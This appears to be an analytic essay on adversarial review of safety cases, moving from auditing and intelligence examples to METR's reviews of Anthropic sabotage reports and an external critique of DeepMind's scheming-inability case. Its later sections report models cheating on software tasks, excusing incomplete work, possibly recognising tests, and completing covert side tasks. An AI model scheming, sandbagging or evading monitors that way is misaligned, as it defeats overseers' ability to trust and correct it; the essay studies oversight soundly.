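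As a simplified example, suppose hospitals already use an insulin pump under supervision, and a regulator can approve it for home use, withdraw it, or change nothing. One inquiry might find evidence for home use, and another might find evidence for withdrawal. If only one inquiry finds evidence, the regulator acts on it. If both do, the findings cancel out and the regulator changes nothing, as it would if neither had found evidence.

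The example rests on four assumptions:

- Each inquiry costs $10,000 in effort and has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding something.
- The regulator can't observe effort and can pay only according to the final decision.
- Investigators care only about money, and the regulator can't fine them.
- Nobody can forge evidence or, for the moment, hide it.

A bonus for leaving the pump where it is would reward an investigator who did nothing, so the regulator has to pay the bonus for moving it instead. An investigator who runs one inquiry has a 30 per cent chance of the bonus. Running both raises the chance only to 42 per cent (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the investigator gets nothing when both succeed. The second inquiry takes $10,000 of effort and adds 12 percentage points, so it is worth running only if the bonus is at least $10,000/0.12, or about $83,300. With that bonus, the regulator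 pays an average of $35,000 for two inquiries that take $20,000 of effort.

Now suppose the regulator hires one advocate for home use and another for withdrawal, and pays each only if their own side wins. An advocate who does the work wins if they find something and their opponent doesn't, which happens 21 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7), while an idle advocate never wins. A bonus of about $47,600 (10,000/0.21) is enough to make each of them work, and pays each $10,000 on average. The same two inquiries then cost the regulator $20,000 instead of $35,000.

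That comparison favours the neutral investigator by requiring a commitment to both inquiries in advance. A real investigator would see the first result before starting the second inquiry. If the first found evidence for home use, the investigator would stop, because the bonus would already be secure and the second inquiry would cost $10,000 and carry a 30 per cent chance of losing it. A bigger bonus would strengthen the incentive to stop, since there would be more to lose. In 9 cases out of 100 (0.3 × 0.3), the regulator would change the pump's status on evidence that the second inquiry would have cancelled out.

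Hiding evidence leads to the same mistake. A neutral investigator who has found both pieces of evidence can hand over only one and collect the bonus. An advocate has no reason to hide evidence for their own side, and the opponent supplies the rest. But an advocate who finds evidence against their own side will want to hide it, so opposed advocates protect a decision from concealment only when both can get at the evidence. Suppose the maker's advocate holds a record of overdoses that the opponent has a 30 per cent chance of finding independently. The record stays hidden 70 per cent of the time. If the opponent can search the maker's files and would find it 90 per cent of the time, that falls to 10 per cent.

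The assumption about pay can be relaxed. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, lets pay depend on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision, and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. The assumption about motives matters more, because many engineers would run the second inquiry simply to learn the answer, and an employer who trusts such a person has less need for a rival.

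Partisans can also come to believe what they argue. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), in a review of law and social science, argues that playing an adversarial role biases people's interpretation of the evidence towards their own side. If so, an advocate for withdrawing the pump would be a poor choice to make the final decision, even if they started out fair-minded.

### The courtroom experiments

The economic argument depends on the judge weighing both sides correctly. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposed advocates help a judge who already leans one way. They asked students to decide an invented assault case in which the accused pleaded self-defence. Some students were first led to expect guilt by learning about similar cases in which the accused looked guilty. The students then received the same facts from either two opposed advocates or one neutral presenter.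 The expectation of guilt had less influence on those who heard from the advocates.

The researchers supplied the facts in that experiment, so it tested presentation rather than investigation. In a follow-up, they had law students gather the facts themselves. Students who represented the side with the weaker evidence searched harder than the others, and the people judging the case thought the two sides were more evenly matched than they were.

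In a safety case, this distortion can run in either direction. If most of the evidence suggests the system is safe, a determined critic may make a good system look doubtful, which wastes time and money but seldom leads to deaths. If most of the evidence suggests the system is dangerous, the developer's advocate has more reason than the critic to search for favourable evidence, and may make a bad system look like an open question. The second distortion could easily be the larger one, because the developer also has more staff and better access.

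These students formed their expectations during an experiment and had no stake in the verdict. The result is evidence that hearing opposing sides present their cases can weaken a mild expectation, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so would sway a manager whose product launch depends on the answer.

### The Gujarat audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute have to submit audits by private firms. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

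About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. If all the violations they reported were real, they cleared 93 of every 100 plants, and 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A regulator would have learned almost nothing from a clean audit, which lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only from 59 per cent to 56.

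Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants then reduced emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Few remedies for biased evaluation are this well supported. The researchers could measure emissions from the plants' chimneys, so nobody had to rate the quality of a document. The reform improved the evidence about emissions, and the plants polluted less as a result.

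However, Duflo and colleagues described the old system as largely corrupted. Many of its auditors were probably knowingly reporting false numbers, whereas the accountants in the laboratory experiments had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong. Random assignment and a central fund remove the reason for both kinds of error. Repeat measurements may work better against deliberate cheats, who can calculate the risk of getting caught, than against honest evaluators who don't expect to be wrong. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

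To copy the scheme for safety cases, an organisation could have developers pay into a common fund and have a separate body assign qualified evaluators at random from a list. A second team could then rerun a sample of the tests. If an evaluator had misreported 10 results out of 100, rerunning 20 at random would expose at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. Random assignment needs a reasonably long list, but few organisations can examine an advanced AI system. Much of a safety case also consists of judgements that nobody can check by rerunning a test.

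### Israel's devil's advocate unit

A critic can be well placed and well informed but still have no power over the decision. Israeli military intelligence has employed official critics since it failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. It had misread the intentions of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. According to Al Majalla, it set up a Department of Control the following year to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. The department is better known as Ipcha Mistabra, from an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

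Bar (2024), in *7 October*, explains that as part of the same remedy, Israel also created analytic departments in its other two main intelligence agencies, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, and let them send their own estimates and raw intelligence directly to political leaders. These departments could be authentic dissenters because they reached their own conclusions from their own information. Bar argues that over the years this variety of views gave way to consensus again.

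On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza and killed at least 1,195 people. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit had warned four times in the preceding three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters that challenged the prevailing assessment, sent in late September to all the senior military and political decision-makers. The Cipher Brief also describes two written assessments from that September, which argued that Hamas's view of the world had changed.

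The warnings evidently reached the right people, but those people held the view that the letters attacked. The Cipher Brief describes it as an article of faith among them. The unit had also lost standing. By then it had only a handful of staff, and Bar adds that the army had lowered its commander's rank. This decline may have led leaders to ignore the unit, or they may have allowed it because they were already ignoring the unit.

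The warnings look more decisive in hindsight than they could have looked in September. A unit whose job is to contradict will also issue warnings in quiet times. If leaders put the chance of an attack that month at 1 per cent, and the unit was twice as likely to send such a letter before an attack as at other times, the letter alone should have raised their estimate to about 2 per cent. They would have needed to examine the letter's reasoning to justify a higher estimate. The intelligence failure had several other causes, so a stronger unit might not have prevented it.

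A safety team can give its critic more authority without letting the critic make every decision. For example, if the critic rejects the authors' written answer to a serious objection, the team could let the critic appeal to someone with no stake in the launch date. A critic with a full veto who is blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to refuse everything.

### What AI evaluators could publish in 2026

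AI developers decide for themselves how much authority to give outside critics, and the terms changed quickly during 2026. In March, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove sensitive information, though METR could disclose any removals. METR reworded only one minor point, about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's, and wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

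A developer's power to block reviews can mislead readers even when the review they see wasn't blocked. Suppose a developer secretly commissions three independent reviews of an unsafe system, each with a 30 per cent chance of being favourable, and publishes only a favourable one. It would get at least one favourable review 66 per cent of the time. METR's agreement with Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked the review, outsiders would at least have known that one was missing.

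METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic removed from its own public report. It asked what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. It accepted all five, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The review therefore gave readers who can't see the missing text an outsider's opinion on whether they needed to see it.

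In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. However, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

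The companies reasonably worried that an evaluator who worked inside one developer and then a rival could carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. According to the same report, the parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such supervision would protect secrets but also let the company see which problems the evaluators were investigating.

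On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

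Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company created three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable in its first review.

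Since GPT-4, outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing in which the teams use their own methods. In The Indian Express, OpenAI said its standard practice on publication is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The same report mentions a type of contract, already used by AI developers, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it could use such a clause to remove much more than trade secrets.

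| Agreement | Power to stop publication | What the developer could redact |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, March | Anthropic had a veto | Sensitive information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, October | None | Narrow categories of information |
| Lowest tier of evaluators at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's approval needed | Covered by the need for approval |
| OpenAI's standard practice, as it described it in October | None over the full text, according to OpenAI | Confidential information |

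Anthropic compares its new arrangement with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, since a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference, which the blogger SE Gyges (2026) identifies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. A bank examiner answers to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish, which can embarrass a company into acting but doesn't oblige anyone to stop a release.

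Developers usually control the timing of an evaluation too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whole companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals instead of waiting for public releases. Evaluators on such a schedule don't have to finish in the last days before a launch, when an objection is most disruptive and least welcome.

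### The redactions in METR's November report

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff had spent 11 weeks with internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

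This work was separate from the October agreement and began before it, and Anthropic had a much broader right to redact any non-public information. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's account of the result in German. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

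METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different view. Outsiders could not check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had redacted the analysis of those obstacles, as the commentator Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

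METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He called it a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

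His argument justifies keeping some details from the public, but not from every other qualified reader. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence and apply the four questions METR asked about Anthropic's redactions in March. It could then tell the public whether the withheld evidence supported the conclusion.

The publication of an uncomfortable result is some evidence of METR's independence, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. The evidence would be stronger if the company had disagreed with the result, but McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

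### Who pays the evaluators

METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to models and free tokens, the units they bill by. Donations cover its other costs. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months on its *Updates* page. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR also refuses money from employees of the companies it evaluates, and names donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Longview Philanthropy.

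Critics also look at where an evaluator's funders get their money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR ultimately depends on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to that organisation.

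Even if Bass is right about the money, the incentive would be remote. An evaluator would have to soften a review in the hope of raising the value of shares held by a charity that might later make a grant. Donors can also create the opposite incentive. Several of METR's funders have close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly emphasises the dangers of AI, and alarming findings might impress them more than reassuring ones.

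SE Gyges makes a stronger objection, about personal ties instead of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that under the stricter rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. The agents in the company-sale experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee, so refusing payment may remove less of the bias than it appears to. However, METR has publicly rejected some of Anthropic's reasoning, and few outsiders without such ties would have the expertise to do so.

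The consulting company Accenture is in a more familiar position, because its AI business, Faculty, is an evaluator that Anthropic chose and pays directly. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

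Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection that a small consultancy would lack. But the company being examined still chooses and pays its examiner, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding evaluators, and it has discussed trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

### Whether staff can speak to the critic

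An outside evaluator depends on employees to explain where to look, and they may say less about a problem when a manager is listening. The day before Anthropic announced its October terms, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

Confidentiality rules can also keep people quiet. Suppose a developer disciplines an engineer for giving an evaluator a confidential file. The rule may be reasonable, but colleagues who don't know exactly what the engineer did wrong may stop talking to evaluators altogether. An evaluator would find this hard to detect, because employees don't usually say that they are holding back.

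Giving staff clear permission in advance would reduce the problem. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. Before the work starts, both organisations could sign a list of what staff may discuss with an evaluator. This would protect employees who keep to it and make a real breach easier to prove.

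## What adversarial review has changed in AI safety cases

A critic's effect on a safety case is easiest to trace when both the objections and the authors' revisions are recorded. AI developers and their reviewers have produced only a few such records, mostly from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In one of those reviews, a question from METR led Anthropic to find evidence that something it had told METR might be wrong. Most of the other changes were to how Anthropic argued from evidence it already had.

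### Anthropic's 2025 pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was a practice version of the safety case Anthropic expected to need for more capable models. It assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put that risk at very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4.

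Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the Stress-Testing team's review. Anthropic (2025) let both teams read the passages it planned to remove from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate. Each team also wrote down how confident it was in the report's conclusions.

The internal team was reviewing its own company's report, so it had good access but limited independence. It accepted that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. METR reached much the same position. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began work.

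The most important change came from a question about how Opus 4 was trained. The model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic relied partly on that text to judge whether the model had harmful intentions. The text is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or penalised what the model writes there. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

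This correction improved the evidence but weakened the case for safety, so authors who wanted approval would have had little reason to look for it. Anthropic also moved away from this kind of pressure when it trained two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. METR's contribution to that change is less clear, because Bowman and colleagues attribute it to the drafting process and both reviews together.

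METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because if one in five relevant employees knew of a mistake, it would miss the mistake 80 per cent of the time.

### What METR counted

An earlier draft of METR's review of the pilot report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and significant if it creates real uncertainty about some claim but does not change the main conclusion. The published review listed no critical issues, which METR defines as objections that probably would affect the conclusion.

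The number of objections on METR's list fell from 23 to 12. Some of the 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of its original objections. Anthropic had also dealt with some points that METR raised in conversation and never put on the list.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. The reviewers counted their own objections, and the total depends on how they divided them. In a later review, for example, METR counted a weakness that affected three routes to sabotage as one significant issue, but another reviewer might have counted it as three. There was also no comparison group. Anthropic spent more than two months revising the pilot report and would probably have found some of the unclear passages without reviewers.

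### The Opus 4.6 report

The record is more detailed for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic gave METR on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report six days later. METR then published separate reviews of the two versions, along with the text of every objection it had removed.

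The first review lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues. The second lists 6 and 9, so the revision removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. METR also deleted a ninth entry, which it had already settled with Anthropic privately. METR published its objections but not Anthropic's new wording, so the table sorts the objections by what would have answered each one.

| METR's objection | Severity | What would answer it |
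|---|---|---|
| The argument about the model's goals dealt mainly with one kind of training, reinforcement learning | Significant | Fuller reasoning |
| The report did not state clearly which abilities sabotage would require | Significant | Clearer wording |
| The report found no active attempts to hide problems, but the model often made excuses for incomplete work | Minor | Narrower claim |
| The report compared the model's access with one employee's, but the model might find more weaknesses | Minor | Narrower claim |
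| Staff might notice a problem spreading inside Anthropic, but not among outside users | Minor | Narrower claim |
| The report ran two separate claims together | Minor | Clearer wording |
| The report gave no reason for thinking that poisoned training data would have little effect | Minor | Fuller reasoning |
| The report gave no reason for calling one kind of misalignment unlikely | Minor | Fuller reasoning |
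| The report left out the model's low score on one test | Settled privately | Publishing an existing result |

The revision removed eight objections. Three required a narrower claim, five required fuller or clearer reasoning, and none required a new experiment. Anthropic could have answered some just by deleting a sentence.

Better reasoning can still improve a safety case. Once authors separate two claims, critics can test each one. The objection about reinforcement learning also affected METR's judgement. METR had only "mostly agreed" that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and after the revision it agreed. This was the only one of METR's 15 agreement ratings that changed.

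Two of the objections only partly disappeared. METR no longer listed the objection about the abilities needed for sabotage, but in its summary of the revised report it still criticised the lack of falsifiable predictions. It also kept the model's excuses for incomplete work on its list of misaligned behaviour. Revising the report could make its claims fit that behaviour better, but could not change the model.

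Most of the six remaining significant issues were about whether Anthropic's tests could detect a dangerous model. METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour, such as cheating on software tasks, that made METR doubt whether the tests had caught everything. METR was "uncertain" both before and after the revision about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

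Anthropic could hardly have run the experiments needed to settle this in six days. But lack of time doesn't explain why another issue remained, since fixing it only required adding one condition. The 2025 pilot report had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left this condition out, and the revised version still didn't include it after METR asked Anthropic to put it back.

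METR's longer-term requests had little visible effect by then either. In October 2025 it had recommended that Anthropic predict how well its models would perform, develop tests that could set an upper limit on their abilities, and find out whether the models could tell a test from real use. It raised versions of all three points again in March. The 2026 report did not meet these requests, which would have improved the evidence most. Anthropic may have been working on them, and its models were improving in the meantime, which makes an upper limit harder to establish.

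### Evidence that only METR saw

The public counts leave out changes METR made before it finished its first review of the Opus 4.6 report. Because of information Anthropic gave it privately, METR had withdrawn three minor objections and downgraded a significant one to minor. Reversing these changes gives at least 26 original objections, 9 of them significant. Private answers settled 3, the revision removed 8, and 15 remained.

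The objection that METR downgraded concerned whether any of the model's training tasks rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the tasks, and it gave METR more of the results, along with details of human checks and further scans. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those and found no sign that they were more worrying than the rest.

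Private information did not always help Anthropic. METR had been concerned that the model did well in a test of whether it could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic replied that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both responses are reasonable, because a flawed test is weak evidence of danger and also a sign that the people running the tests can miss flaws.

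New evidence therefore influenced the review, but much of it went to METR and not into the safety case. Of the three objections METR settled privately, only the one about the low test score led to new information in the revised report. For the other two, readers have METR's brief description of what Anthropic told it and must trust METR's judgement that the answers were good enough.

Whenever a developer settles an outside reviewer's objection by privately sharing new information, the reviewer could ask the developer to add that information to the safety case or give a reason for keeping it secret. Later reviewers would then not have to raise the same objection.

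### The automated research section

In May, METR reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that dealt with AI systems automating research. The main evidence in that part was a survey of 16 staff. METR again wrote two reviews. The original review listed five significant and four minor issues, and the updated one listed four significant and three minor issues.

| Anthropic report | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
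|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research section, February 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

Both issues that METR removed in May concerned how Anthropic had described the survey. The significant one was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Correcting that makes the report more accurate but adds no evidence about what the model could do. METR removed both issues before Anthropic had published the changes, because it expected Anthropic to make them, so the last row of the table shows the effect of a promised revision.

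The four remaining significant issues were more serious, and rewriting the description of the survey could not have fixed any of them. Two were about whether the survey could measure what Anthropic needed to know, and two were about gaps between the survey and the report's conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It argued first that a model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of a very skilled human and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and second that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

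In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues followed Leveson's proposal and tried to show that the system was not safe. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was no repeated exchange like the one between METR and Anthropic.

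The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then searched each step for defeaters, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases.

#### The attack on the first step

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to sabotage one. In its diagram, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim. The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees.

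They also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary checks without any stealth.

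CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The events show that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a change that causes harm on this scale, but because both were accidents, they do not show how easily someone who intended harm could get a damaging change approved. DeepMind's first step needed more support than a comparison with employees.

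#### The weight of the tests

The second step depended on test results, which the reviewers weighed using the reasoning behind likelihood ratios. They judged the evidence moderate for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

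The same test results can strongly support the narrow claim that a model lacks a skill, but only weakly support the broader claim that it would not be dangerous in use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of models without the skill do badly on the tests, compared with 20 per cent of models that have it. A bad score then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of the narrow claim, which turns even odds into an 82 per cent probability. But some models might do badly on the tests and still be dangerous in use, where they have better tools and more information. If 60 per cent of models that would be dangerous in use also do badly on the tests, the ratio for the broader claim is only 1.5, which turns even odds into a 60 per cent probability.

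The reviewers did not publish their own probabilities in the main text because they considered them too subjective, and because the test results overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that the output was not directly useful.

#### The counter-cases

Each of the three counter-cases attacked something that DeepMind's conclusion depended on:

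- The tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. They covered a narrow range of situations, some of them overlapped, and DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best.
- DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing how it would work. An AI system can also produce more work than people can realistically check.
- DeepMind offered evidence about the model but not about the organisation and processes around it, which industries such as aviation also require.

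The third would apply to almost any AI safety case that rests on testing a model, so it is more useful to someone writing rules for the whole industry than to someone comparing this safety case with another. The reviewers acknowledged that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

The reviewers also judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. If it was research, DeepMind may never have intended to include some of the missing parts, such as a detailed description of the system and its users. The objections to the argument's two main steps would still stand, because they don't depend on its purpose.

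#### What the first reading found

Many of the doubts that the team later developed were already in its members' pooled notes from their first reading of the safety case. On that reading, all of them could tell that the case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering spotted more of the problems.

At the end of the project, the team reread its first notes and found four significant points it had never developed. One was that DeepMind had examined whether Gemini could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it partly.

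This suggests that a few days of reading by experienced critics can provide much of the benefit of a full review with a small part of the effort. The comparison is informal, because the same people wrote both sets of objections and judged how well they matched. The team had also spent the week before the first reading studying methods for reviewing safety cases, so its members had some preparation. They still needed the later work to check DeepMind's sources and find real incidents that supported their early doubts.

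The reviewers found grounds for rejecting the case almost at once. They thought that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their time constructing that information themselves. A developer could save its reviewers this effort by answering their first doubts before they begin the detailed work.

The reviewers had a stake of their own. They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield helped create, and he also helped plan the review and write the paper. The paper concludes that the method brought out important concerns. That may be true, but no similar team reviewed the same safety case using another method, and the results of the first reading leave it unclear how much the method added.

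The project was also a single round of criticism of a safety case that DeepMind had already published, so it has no equivalent of METR's counts before and after a revision. The paper is evidence that outsiders with little access can find serious weaknesses, but not that finding them led to a better safety case.

### Whether any verdict changed

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in the 2025 review and in both reviews of Opus 4.6, perhaps because Anthropic was right. METR had its own evidence that these models were limited, and it showed it was willing to criticise Anthropic's arguments.

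But METR also had evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks by the March review, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. Its agreement in May also depended on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. The same reviewers might therefore have reached a harsher verdict before the release, when Anthropic could still have acted on it.

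Anthropic changed one of its main ratings in August 2026, raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's earlier criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic's August report also covered newer models, which alone could explain the change.

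METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

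METR had a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive internal data when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated how much AI development at the company was speeding up.

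This disagreement matters more than most of those on METR's earlier lists. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so a developer can be right that the risk is low and still miss the warning. The disagreement also depended on METR being able to compare the public report with internal data that other readers never saw.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in his reply to METR, which ETV Bharat reprints, that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, and would announce new safety measures. If Anthropic decided because of METR's work that its July models had crossed the threshold, that would be better evidence of a reviewer's influence than any fall in the number of objections.

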